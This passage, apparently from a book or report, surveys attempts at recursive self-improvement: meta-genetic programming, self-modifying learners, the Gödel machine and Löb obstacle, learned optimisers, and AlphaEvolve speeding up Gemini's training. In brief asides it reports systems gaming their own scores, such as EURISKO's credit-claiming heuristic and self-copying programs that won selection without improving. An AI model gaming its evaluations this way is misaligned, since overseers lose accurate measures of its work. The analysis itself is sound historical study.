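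Letting the operators modify one another would have made the system self-referential. Edmonds described this but left it for later work. He also thought it unlikely that the operators best at modifying logical expressions would be best at modifying operators, because the tasks differ. This is a serious problem for any form of recursive self-improvement, because gains compound only if skill at the task, or at improving solutions to it, carries over to improving the improver.

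### Programs that make their own offspring

Lee Spector, at Hampshire College, eliminated the separate population of operators. In what he called autoconstructive evolution, each program contains both the code that attempts the task and the code that makes its offspring. A program with a better way of making offspring should have better descendants, which also inherit that method.

Programs can alter their own code more easily in Push, a language made for evolving programs. Spector's *Genetic Programming with Push* describes a language that has almost no grammar and keeps each type of data in its own stack, a pile from which instructions take their inputs and to which they return their results. An instruction that finds too few inputs does nothing, so nearly any sequence of instructions will run. Program code is one of the data types, so a Push program can take a piece of its own code, alter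 it and put it back in much the same way as it adds two numbers.

The first system of this kind, Pushpop, appeared in 2001. While being tested on a problem, a program could also build code on a stack, and whatever it left there became its child. Spector supplied no mutation or crossover. Most random programs made no usable children at first, so the system filled the gaps with new random programs until the population could reproduce without help. He also had to ban exact copies, because a program that copies itself perfectly reproduces most reliably but never improves. Pushpop solved simple formula-finding problems similar to the one above, and its populations evolved varied ways of reproducing. It was more useful for studying how reproduction evolves than for solving problems.

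AutoPush, in 2010, was meant to be more practical. It separated reproduction from problem-solving tests, gave each child a single parent, and favoured lines of descent in which performance was still changing. Spector acknowledged that neither autoconstructive evolution nor meta-genetic programming had yet been shown to solve problems better than standard methods. Because he was a leading advocate of the approach, his acknowledgement is strong evidence that the results of the 1990s had not led to a generally better form of genetic programming.

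Six years later, Spector and several colleagues did get an autoconstructive system to solve a harder problem. The evolved program had to print a text with every space replaced by a line break and return the number of characters that weren't spaces. The task is easy for a human programmer but was a standard benchmark for program synthesis, the automatic writing of ordinary software. Part of the success came from choosing parents differently. The new method goes through the test cases in random order and at each one keeps only the programs that did best, which protects programs that are good at an unusual part of the task. The researchers also required evidence that each program could produce children different from itself.

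The variation methods seem to have evolved during these runs, but the 2016 comparison looked closely at single successful runs and described the evidence as anecdotal. Standard genetic programming in Push had already solved the same benchmark. The result shows that a system can evolve its own variation operators and still solve a moderately hard problem, but it gives no reason to think that the evolved operators were better than the usual ones.

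### The case that it worked

Edmonds's results support the most favourable reading of this history. His evolving operators found a solution with about half the evaluations and less than half the computing time of standard genetic programming, and both totals included the work of evolving the operators. He also tried standard genetic programming with ranking, found that it did worse, and used the better version for the comparison, so he did not deliberately weaken the baseline. If his best runs were typical, then within a single run evolving the operators saved more computing time than it took, whereas the nested search would need 40,000 further runs to do so.

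Teller and Spector both got useful variation operators from code that began as random or nearly random, and Teller did so for a kind of program that had no established operator. In *Evolutionary Software Improvement for Instruction Set Meta-evolution*, Orlov and Sipper accepted that evolution could produce only fairly small pieces of software, so they used it to refine the set of basic instructions from which their own genetic programming system, Megavac, built its programs. This is a modest kind of self-improvement, since it changes only one part of the improver.

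A changed improver found solutions, and on one problem it found them faster, so these systems achieved at least some structural recursion in the sense used earlier. The evidence that the recursion was effective is much weaker, mostly because Edmonds's experiment lacked a control. He compared evolving operators with standard crossover, but not with the same starting operators held fixed for the whole run. His operators came from a language that he had adjusted by hand after the first failures, and they could make several substitutions at once. A fixed random sample of operators from this language might also have beaten crossover on parity, in which case the improvement would be due mostly to Edmonds rather than to the evolution of the operators.

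A second control would test for acceleration by running the operators from generation 30 on a fresh random population and comparing them with the operators from generation 1 on the same budget. None of these experiments included this control. The plateau in the 2001 results suggests that the later operators were no better than the earlier ones, at least once the expressions had grown large, but the remaining problem may also have been harder, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

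### Why the gains stayed small

Schmidhuber's explanation in 1987 was that computers were too weak. The arithmetic above supports this for many stacked levels of full runs, but weak computers explain much less about the experiments that researchers actually did. Edmonds's operators added only a third to the number of evaluations in each generation, and his system was quicker overall. By Schmidhuber's estimate, the cost of computing also fell by a factor of about 100,000 between the mid-1990s and 2020. By 2016 a billion small evaluations was a manageable experiment, yet autoconstructive evolution had only just solved a problem that standard methods had already solved. Cheaper computers would also have helped standard genetic programming, which remained the method to beat. Edmonds made a similar point in both versions of his paper, arguing that much of the power of genetic programming comes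 from its simplicity and low computational demands, and that any cleverer method has to improve results enough to justify its extra computation.

The experiments support a second explanation much more strongly, that the systems could not identify which operators were good. In Edmonds's system, 200 operators produced 600 expressions in each generation, so the average operator got about three tries, or nine over the three generations used to average its score. That is very little evidence for judging a random process.

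Suppose, for example, that an operator reduces the fitness of 99 out of 100 programs to 0.98 of its former value and raises that of the hundredth to 1.5 times. Its average score is about 0.985, so it looks worse than an operator that copies programs unchanged, which scores 1. But selection will discard most of the damaged programs and keep the one big improvement, so this operator is far more valuable than the copier. In nine tries, it has only about a 9 per cent chance of producing even one such improvement, so the system will usually discard it before one appears.

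An operator's benefits can also appear late, since it may produce a mediocre program whose descendants solve the problem five generations later. Edmonds's and Teller's scores both ignored anything after the first change. Testing each operator in a full run would capture the later benefits but would again require a billion evaluations, so researchers chose less accurate scores that took less computation. Teller described the same weakness in genetic programming generally. Selection can show that a program is better than, say, 82.2 per cent of the population, whereas the usual method for training a neural network can show that a particular weight should be 5 per cent larger. An operator's evolution is guided by even less information than a program's, because the system judges the operator only by the programs it happens to have changed.

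Another suggestion is that most random edits break a program. Teller thought this was a fundamental problem. Interesting programs are rare among all possible programs, and they become rarer as the language becomes more powerful. Recursive programs, which call themselves, are especially fragile because a small change to a correct one usually makes it completely wrong. Lenat had run into a similar problem when AM's definitions reached half a page.

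In Edmonds's trial, though, the crossover-like operators lowered fitness by only about 2 per cent on average, since a logical expression with one changed branch still gets many of the 16 cases right. Standard genetic programming also produces broken programs, so such damage can't explain why evolved operators failed to outperform it, but it does help explain why both methods remained confined to small problems. Operators may also be more vulnerable than the programs they modify, because one bad edit to an operator affects everything it later produces.

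Copying caused trouble in two quite different systems, which makes it one of the better supported explanations. Edmonds's copiers took over because leaving a program unchanged scored higher than most attempts to change it. They came back, in effect, when the depth limit stopped other changes from helping. In Pushpop the danger was more direct, because a program that copied itself perfectly could pass on its reproductive code without getting better at the task. EURISKO's credit-claiming heuristic had succeeded in much the same way.

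Both researchers limited the damage from copying, one with a penalty and the other with a ban, but neither remedy addressed the cause. A program can avoid the ban by making a trivial change to its child, and an operator can avoid the penalty by making a change that hardly matters. The 2016 system therefore had to check that a program's children were properly varied. A person added each new rule after noticing a way for the population to stop improving. The problem is closely related to poor credit assignment, because copying would not have been rewarded if the systems had been able to measure long-term improvement.

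The remaining explanation is that these systems had no store of knowledge to build on. A human programmer fixing a bug draws on years of experience with other programs, but mutation uses no such experience, and an evolved operator reflects only what was selected for in its own run. Edmonds's operators began as random trees, and he did not report reusing them on another problem.

Some systems kept a little knowledge. Teller gave his programs a library of subroutines that any program in the population could call. At the end of each generation, the system replaced the least useful subroutines with ones from the most successful programs. This helped the programs with their task but left open whether operators could learn general lessons about how to change code.

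None of these experiments directly tested whether the lack of stored knowledge was the cause, so that explanation remains plausible but has little evidence behind it. Edmonds could have tested it without much difficulty by evolving operators on four-input parity, keeping them, and using them from the start on five-input parity or an unrelated problem. If they had outperformed both standard crossover and new random operators on an equal budget, that would have shown an improver carrying its gains forward. Edmonds listed trials on a variety of problems as future work. When researchers later used language models as variation operators, the models brought a great deal of knowledge about code, most of it learned from programs that people had written.

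## Self-modifying learners and learned optimisers, 1993 to 2023

Meta-genetic programming did not credit its operators for improvements that appeared late. Schmidhuber's 1994 success-story algorithm was one way around this problem. In 2003 he set a stricter standard, allowing a machine to rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would be beneficial. Researchers at Google later took a more practical route. They trained neural networks to train other neural networks, and kept the ones that did best on a large set of tasks.

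### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that picks its actions using a table of probabilities called its policy. Some actions change the policy. Before each change, the learner saves the old values on a stack so that it can restore them later.

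From time to time the learner checks whether its changes have paid off. Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to time *t*, and let *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on be the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. After each check, the following must hold:

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂))/(*t* − *t*₂) < …

In words, the reward per unit of time since each surviving change must be higher than the rate since the surviving change before it. The learner checks the newest change first. If that change fails, the learner restores the policy from before it and checks the next newest, until it reaches one that passes.

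Suppose a learner makes changes at steps 100, 200 and 300, when its total reward is 10, 30 and 60. The table gives its reward per step at step 300, just before the third change, and at step 400 for two possible outcomes.

| Measured from | Step 300, total 60 | Step 400, total 75 | Step 400, total 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.165 |
| Change at step 100 | 0.250 | 0.217 | 0.187 |
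| Change at step 200 | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.180 |
| Change at step 300 | – | 0.150 | 0.060 |

If the total is 75, the learner undoes only the newest change. If the total is 66, it also undoes the change made at step 200, which had looked good a hundred steps earlier. In both cases, it keeps the change made at step 100.

This test is better than those used in meta-genetic programming. It credits a change with all the reward that follows, including reward from later changes that it made possible. Time spent on learning also counts against a change, because the test measures all elapsed time.

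But it is still a before-and-after comparison without a control. The learner will keep useless changes if the tasks get easier, and may discard good ones if they get harder. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledged that the learner has only one measurement of each change's usefulness, and that they could say nothing general about how fast the learner would improve.

### What the experiments found

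In one set of experiments, an agent had to reach up to seven goals in a maze. It could sense only whether the way was clear ahead, to the left or to the right. It used Levin search to look for short programs that led to each goal. Levin search gives every possible program a share of the running time equal to its probability, and keeps doubling the total time. An adaptive version made the instructions in successful programs more probable, so they would come up sooner in the next search.

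The researchers introduced the goals in four sets of increasing difficulty. Plain Levin search needed 39.4 million steps in total to find every goal in each set for the first time. The adaptive version, which retained useful instructions, needed 980,000, about a fortieth as many. Adding the success-story algorithm, which undid harmful changes, cut this by roughly another third, to 671,000. At the end, 63 changes were still in force with the algorithm, compared with 996 without it.

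Most of the discarded changes had fitted the policy too closely to earlier goals. For example, after the agent reached the fifth goal, the policy strongly favoured the shortest program for reaching it, but the sixth goal needed a rather different program. The algorithm undid some of these changes when too much time had passed without new reward, and the agent then found the sixth goal sooner.

The rule for adjusting probabilities stayed fixed in these maze experiments, but a second system could change it. That system's policy was a table of probabilities for simple instructions such as "add" and "multiply". One instruction raised the probability of another by 15 per cent and could also raise its own. The system was self-referential because its learning method consisted of sequences of these instructions.

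The system had to learn five functions, from *x* + *y* to (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸, moving gradually to harder ones as its reward improved. After about 100 million trials, it could compute the last function almost perfectly with a six-instruction program. The researchers estimated that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many. The system made about 500,000 changes to itself and kept about 200 of them.

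The factor of a billion is weak evidence that self-reference helped, because the experimenters had arranged the functions so that each was a small step from the one before. A system with a fixed learning rule might also have done well on that sequence, and they did not report trying one. The self-modifying system did change itself less often once there was little left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to tell how far it had used self-modification to learn about self-modification.

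They also summarised an experiment in which two agents in a simulated space of 600 by 500 pixels had to find two keys and open two doors before either could reach the goal. At first the agents reached it about once every 300,000 cycles. Over 130,000 trials, the average length of a trial fell by a factor of 60. Several versions of a standard learning method had failed to solve the same task. These learners achieved structural recursion, and the long-term test helped them, but no experiment isolated the benefit of letting them change how they learned.

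### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm relied on accumulated statistics and could not guarantee the best possible changes. Schmidhuber later explained that he designed the Gödel machine for this reason. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how formal statements can refer to themselves.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher. The problem solver may be quite poor at first. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

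The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, its environment and the cost of each operation. They also define its utility, which in the standard version is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

*u* = *E*[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step and *T* is the end of the machine's life. The machine rewrites itself only after proving what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

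*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep searching)

The right-hand side includes the value of better rewrites the machine could find by continuing to search. For example, a rewrite might raise expected reward from 100 to 110 but delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise soon find a rewrite worth 150. Continuing to search is then worth nearly 150, so the inequality is false and the machine does not switch.

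Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost directly. It assumes that the utility can be expressed formally and that the axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, any rewrite the machine carries out has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof relies on the fact that the utility of waiting already accounts for every alternative the searcher might find later. The same argument covers improvements to the improver, because the value of a rewrite includes its effect on all later rewrites.

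The machine's choices are optimal only relative to its axioms, its utility function and its current search method, and it may never find a provable improvement. Its axioms can also be consistent but false. If they misdescribe the hardware or the environment, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

Within those limits, the proof requirement would have prevented some of EURISKO's trouble. The machine can change its utility function only if it can prove that the change is better according to the current function, so a rewrite that merely gave itself a higher score would fail. The requirement does not protect against a badly chosen utility function. If a task rewards endless repetition of one simple action, to use Schmidhuber's example, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

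### Why nobody built a useful one

*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes the state of work on the Gödel machine after ten years. Steunebrink was building one in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland. He had written a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program could inspect and alter itself at about 50 million points per second. He was still encoding a description of the system inside the system, and did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would perform. No useful full version of the Gödel machine seems to have followed.

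One reason is the time needed to find proofs. Schmidhuber's initial searcher uses a form of Levin search, which gives each proof-writing program running time in proportion to its probability. If the right program *w* has probability *P*(*w*) and takes *f* steps to write its proof, the whole search takes about *f*/*P*(*w*) steps. Schmidhuber proved that this is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor, 1/*P*(*w*), can be enormous.

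Suppose there are 32 possible instructions, all equally likely, and the right program has 20 of them. Its probability is 1 in 32²⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰. If it runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10³³ steps. A computer doing a trillion steps per second would need some 40 trillion years. The Gödel machine can speed up its own searcher, but it has to find the proof for that first improvement with the original, slow one. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, blamed the same slowdown for the limited practical use of Levin search. They proposed supplying a few powerful instructions suited to the problem, which brings back some of the human design that the Gödel machine was supposed to make unnecessary.

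The need for a formal model of the world is probably a harder obstacle. Schmidhuber pointed out that the axioms can include probabilities and that researchers already prove theorems about learning in uncertain environments, but such theorems rarely answer the questions that matter in building an AI system. To find out whether a new learning rate improves a language model, engineers train two small models and compare them. A proof would need axioms about the text the model will encounter and a derivation of how training on that text would change billions of weights. Automated provers have improved enormously since 2003, but a better prover does not supply true axioms about the world. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, tests changes to itself instead of proving that they help.

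### The Löb obstacle

There is also a difficulty in logic itself, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Suppose a machine wants to replace itself with a successor that also acts only on proofs, using the same axioms. To approve the successor in general terms, without predicting each of its decisions, the machine has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. It therefore needs to prove, for every relevant statement *φ*:

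if *φ* is provable, then *φ* is true

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules this out. If a consistent system of the usual kind can prove "if *φ* is provable, then *φ*" for some statement *φ*, it can already prove *φ* itself. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. People may have good reason to believe that the system's proofs are sound, but the system cannot derive this in general from its own axioms.

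Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analysed a design very close to the Gödel machine. Their agent has a safe default action and takes a different one only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. With ordinary axioms, it cannot justify even some obviously safe rewrites of itself.

Simply adding the missing assumption leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is to have a certain button pressed, no matter when or by whom. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Waiting therefore seems safe, but every version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox.

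The known fixes are partial. An agent can start with a strong set of axioms and give each successor a slightly weaker set, which the stronger one can prove sound. An agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. Another construction allows endless rewrites, but only for a limited class of statements, such as that a certain disaster does not happen up to any given time.

Reasoning with probabilities might avoid the problem, since Löb's theorem does not carry over directly, but one early system of this kind still suffered from the procrastination paradox. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to modify itself. One of its results assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other, which the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

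The Löb obstacle matters a good deal for guarantees meant to hold through many generations, but it is a less convincing explanation of why nobody built a Gödel machine. A rewrite that provably gives the same outputs in less time may avoid the obstacle altogether, because comparing the two versions may not require showing that their proofs are true. The amount of search required and the lack of a world model would have stopped the project well before it produced a long line of successors.

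### Optimisers that train optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. Large models are usually trained with Adam, published in 2014, or a close variant. Adam computes each adjustment from running averages of gradients from past steps.

A learned optimiser replaces this rule with a small neural network:

*w* ← *w* − *f*(recent gradients; *φ*)

The gradient is the direction and rate at which the error changes with each weight, and *φ* stands for the optimiser's own weights. To train the optimiser, engineers use it on many practice tasks, measure how well the resulting models perform, and adjust *φ* to improve their average performance. Each adjustment requires many steps of ordinary training, so the process takes a lot of computation. Adjusting *φ* also requires a second optimiser, for which researchers normally used Adam.

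A learned optimiser can fill that role too, since *φ* is another set of neural network weights. The two tasks are much more alike here than in genetic programming, where Edmonds had doubted that skill would carry over in this way. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), a paper from Google, trained an optimiser on a large and varied collection of tasks, then used the finished version to train new optimisers from scratch.

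Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, did without Adam even at the start. They created ten optimisers with random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system picked two, tested them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, together with the optimiser that had been training it. Half the time, it then assigned a different member of the group as trainer. The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores.

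At first the optimisers learned slowly or failed completely, as expected when all their trainers were random. After several days they matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster, and eventually beat Adam even when the researchers tuned its learning rate for each task.

This is the clearest case of recursion before language models. The improver changed, the new version trained its successors, and progress sped up.

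The evidence of acceleration is incomplete. Metz and colleagues do not compare the run with one in which Adam trains the same ten optimisers on the same budget. Many learning systems improve slowly at first and faster later, and random optimisers start especially badly. The reported win over Adam is also on the kinds of task used in training. People chose those tasks, the layout of the optimiser and the selection rule, and the system could not change any of them. The fixed layout probably also limits the gains, since there is a limit to how good an update rule a small network of a given design can hold.

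### Networks that change their own weights

In 1992 and 1993, Schmidhuber tried to put the learner and the learning rule into a single network. The network could read and change its own weights as it ran, using special outputs that selected a connection and specified its new value. Ordinary training from outside the network still set its initial weights.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) revived the idea in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. At every step, their matrix of weights *W* turns the input into an answer and also into instructions for its own revision:

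*W* ← *W* + *β*(*v*′ − *v*)*k*ᵀ

The vector *k* works like an address, and the revision moves what the matrix returns there from the old value *v* toward a new value *v*′, with *β* setting how far. The matrix computes all four quantities itself, so changing *W* also changes how it makes later changes. The network did well at recognising new kinds of image from a few examples and at playing simple video games. However, its starting weights still came from standard training, and its changes to itself lasted only for the task at hand.

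Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) removed the outside training in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*. Their networks modify themselves, and a simple scheduler gives more running time to versions that have scored well. The method resembles the success-story algorithm but keeps a population of versions instead of a stack. The networks improved on small problems, such as choosing between slot machines with different odds and balancing a pole on a cart. These tasks were far simpler than training a useful model, and the scheduler and scoring method remained fixed.

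### VeLO and its re-evaluation

The largest test of learned optimisers was VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022) trained on a huge variety of tasks for the equivalent of about 4,000 months on one of Google's AI chips. They wanted an optimiser that would work on new problems without tuning. VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 of their own test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half. They reported that it did less well on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps, limits that both exclude the training of large language models.

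An independent evaluation by Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, was much less favourable. They tested VeLO on training problems from the industry group MLCommons and found that it was no faster than its competitors at reducing the error and did not reliably give better final models. VeLO also did need tuning for one important setting, the planned length of the run. The two results are compatible if VeLO's advantage depended on its test tasks and on how carefully the researchers had tuned its rivals. The second evaluation is the better guide to practical value because it used problems that VeLO's developers had not chosen.

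In December 2023, Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata similarly wrote in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* that problems with stability and with new kinds of task still limited the practical use of learned optimisers, and that nobody fully understood how these optimisers worked.

### Search that found better training rules

Some of the Google work used automated search, without self-reference, to produce training methods. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues evolved whole learning algorithms from empty programs, using only basic mathematical operations. Each candidate had one part to set up its memory, another to make predictions and a third to learn from errors. The search rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way to train them, then added several known refinements, such as averaging the weights over time. The test problems used tiny images,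 and the search produced few ideas that were new to experts.

A later project had a more useful result. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, started an evolutionary search from a version of Adam and scored each variant by training small models with it. They tested promising variants on larger models, and then removed the redundant parts of the winning program by hand. The result was Lion, which fits in three lines:

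*c* = *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*w* ← *w* − *η*(sign(*c*) + *λw*)

*m* ← *β*₂*m* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*

Here *g* is the gradient, *m* is a running average of past gradients, and *λ* sets the strength of a small pull on the weights toward zero. The constants *β*₁ and *β*₂ control how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. Apart from the pull toward zero, Lion uses only the sign of *c*, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount. Lion saves memory by storing one running average for each weight, where Adam stores two.

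In the researchers' tests, Lion matched Adam's accuracy on some large image models with as little as a fifth of the computing. The gains on language models were smaller. By 2023, two years before it announced AlphaEvolve, Google was using Lion, a rule that a machine had largely found, to train a production model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

Lion improved the training of later models, but not the search that had found it. People also chose the starting program, the test models and the final simplification. Lion probably spread more easily because engineers could read its rule, add it to existing code in minutes and run it with little computation, whereas VeLO required them to run an opaque neural network at every step of training.

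### Learned optimisers in 2025 and 2026

Learned optimisers have since come to take much less computation to train. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) trained one called Celo in 24 hours on a single graphics chip, and reported that it outperformed tuned standard optimisers on a range of tasks it had not been trained on. These tasks were still small compared with training a leading language model.

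The established methods are also hard to beat at scale. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues carefully tuned Lion and nine other optimisers and compared them on language models. The best were only about 1.1 times as fast as the standard version of Adam at 1.2 billion weights, though their advantage was larger on smaller models. Muon, one of the better performers, was designed by people. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of it in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model.

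In the thesis *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) wrote that machine learning still depended heavily on optimisers and learning algorithms designed by people. As of late 2026, no company appears to have reported training a leading language model with an optimiser that is itself a neural network. Kirsch's thesis ends by discussing large language models that propose and run experiments. These models can write a new optimiser as ordinary code that people can read and test.

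## AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini, 2023 to 2026

By 2022, language models had learned from a vast amount of human-written code. A few researchers began using them to choose how to change a program, a step that genetic programming had left to chance. The rest of the method stayed much the same. Google DeepMind announced the best-known system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. It uses Gemini models to write code, and one of the programs it improved now helps to train Gemini.

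### A language model in place of random mutation

Random mutation does badly when several changes work only in combination. For example, a 100-line program might need new code on three lines, where no change helps on its own and each line has 50 plausible replacements. A mutation that rewrites three random lines will get all three right about once in 20 billion tries. A language model trained on many similar programs may find all three changes in a few attempts, because programmers usually make them together.

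*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the white paper on the system, illustrates this with a program that trains an image classifier. The language model enlarges the network from three blocks to six. In the same edit, it replaces the Adam optimiser with a variant that also pulls the weights toward zero, with the stated aim of keeping the classifier from fitting its training images too closely. Larger networks are more prone to that problem, so the second change helps offset a risk of the first.

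A language model therefore supplies the stored knowledge that meta-genetic programming lacked. It is a better variation operator, developed by people rather than by evolution. It avoids the problem of working out which operators are good rather than solving it, because its weights stay fixed during a run and no operators have to compete.

Joel Lehman and colleagues took this approach in 2022 to find programs that control simulated robots. Google DeepMind followed in 2023 with FunSearch, which looked for new mathematical objects and rules of thumb. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a fairly small language model. Larger models brought no benefit, so progress in Google's language models would have done little for FunSearch. This ruled out the kind of loop that later made AlphaEvolve interesting.

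### How AlphaEvolve works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a complete program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluator that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines at once, in almost any programming language.

Each cycle starts with the database of earlier programs and their scores. AlphaEvolve samples one program as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It puts them in a prompt with their scores, instructions for proposing a change, and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or a relevant paper.

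The language model replies with one or more edits, each of which quotes a passage of the existing code and gives its replacement. Novikov and colleagues used two models for this. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and produced most of the proposals, while the slower and more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent program to produce a child program.

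The evaluator then runs the child. It can start with small, quick tests and move to harder ones only if the program does well, so bad ideas use little computing time. A promising program may get around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as whether the code is simple. AlphaEvolve adds the child and its scores to the database, where the next cycle can use them. One task takes hundreds or thousands of proposals, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

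The database's design borrows from two methods that preserve variety, which the operators in Edmonds's first trials had destroyed. One keeps the best program of each of many kinds, and the other splits a population into separate groups, or islands. Users can also have programs scored on several measures at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one measure, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied material.

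AlphaEvolve does evolve one part of the improver, the instructions and context in its prompts. The language model can suggest these for later prompts, and AlphaEvolve stores them in a separate database from the programs. Because the prompt shapes the edits, this resembles Edmonds's evolving operators. The language model's weights and the code that runs the loop stay as people made them.

### Removing one part at a time

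Novikov and colleagues disabled parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to find out which mattered. Their main test was a search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. One version had no evolution, so the language model received the same starting program every time. Another used only a small language model. The remaining versions left out the background information, left out the evolving prompts, or let AlphaEvolve change only one function instead of the whole file.

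All five did worse than the full system. The researchers repeated two of the tests, one without evolution and one without background information, on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The full system again did better than both. They averaged three runs for each version and published the results as curves of a combined score, which makes it hard to say how much each part contributed.

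The result without evolution shows that AlphaEvolve does more than repeatedly prompt a good language model with the same question. The small-model result is more important for recursive self-improvement, because if a better language model makes AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements, then progress in Gemini can feed back into AlphaEvolve, which was not possible with FunSearch.

None of these versions used ordinary mutation and crossover with the same evaluator, database and budget, so the tests don't measure how much a language model adds over random changes. The difference is probably very large on programs of this size, since genetic programming researchers were still working in 2016 on problems as simple as replacing spaces with line breaks.

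### The kernel that helps train Gemini

The Gemini case concerns tiling, which means cutting a large matrix multiplication into blocks. An AI chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one, and it has to move numbers into the fast memory before it can multiply them. Without tiling, it would fetch the same numbers again and again. For two square matrices with *n* rows and blocks with *b* rows, the number of fetches is roughly

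2*n*³/*b*

If *n* is 4,096, a kernel with no tiling (*b* = 1) makes about 137 billion fetches. Blocks of 128 rows reduce this to about 1.1 billion. Bigger blocks would reduce it further, but the fast memory has to hold a block from each input and one from the result. Blocks can also fit a matrix badly. With 128-row blocks, for example, a matrix with 130 rows needs a second row of blocks that is almost empty.

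The best block size depends on the shape of the matrices, the layout of the chip, the memory that neighbouring operations need and how the compiler turns source code into instructions for the chip. Engineers could either run a separate search for every shape, which interrupted research whenever the shapes changed, or write a heuristic that picked block sizes for any shape, which took a great deal of expert work.

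AlphaEvolve had to improve such a heuristic for one important kernel in Gemini's training. Yanislav Donchev led this application at Google DeepMind. People chose the task, supplied the starting code and decided to measure the kernel's actual running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. They automatically collected realistic matrix shapes from teams that used the kernel. AlphaEvolve searched with half of these shapes, and the researchers kept the other half to test whether the heuristic also worked on shapes not used in the search.

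This evaluator was much harder to exploit than EURISKO's worth score. A heuristic could not edit the record of its own success, and the only obvious way to get a better score was to make the kernel faster. A heuristic also could not gain speed by computing the wrong answer, because tiling changes the order of the work without changing the mathematical operation.

The winning heuristic made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' heuristic did, and reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1 per cent. Google put it into production. Novikov and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two halves of the shapes, and do not say whether they measured the 1 per cent on a full training run or calculated it from the kernel's speed.

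They also report that AlphaEvolve took days to do work that had required several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the post announcing the system, puts the engineering time at weeks. Either saving may matter more to the pace of research than the 1 per cent, because new chips need new heuristics, and engineers who no longer spend weeks or months on tiling can work on something else.

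### What a 1 per cent saving amounts to

Novikov and colleagues do not state how much of the training time this kernel takes, but their two figures imply it. If the kernel accounts for a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the saving is

saving = *f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With *s* = 1.23 and a saving of 0.01, *f* is about 0.053. If "23 per cent" means that the kernel takes 23 per cent less time, *f* is 0.01/0.23, or about 0.043. The kernel therefore took roughly 4 to 5 per cent of Gemini's training time. If the published saving of 1 per cent is rounded to the nearest whole number, the true saving could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, which would put the kernel's share between about 2 and 8 per cent.

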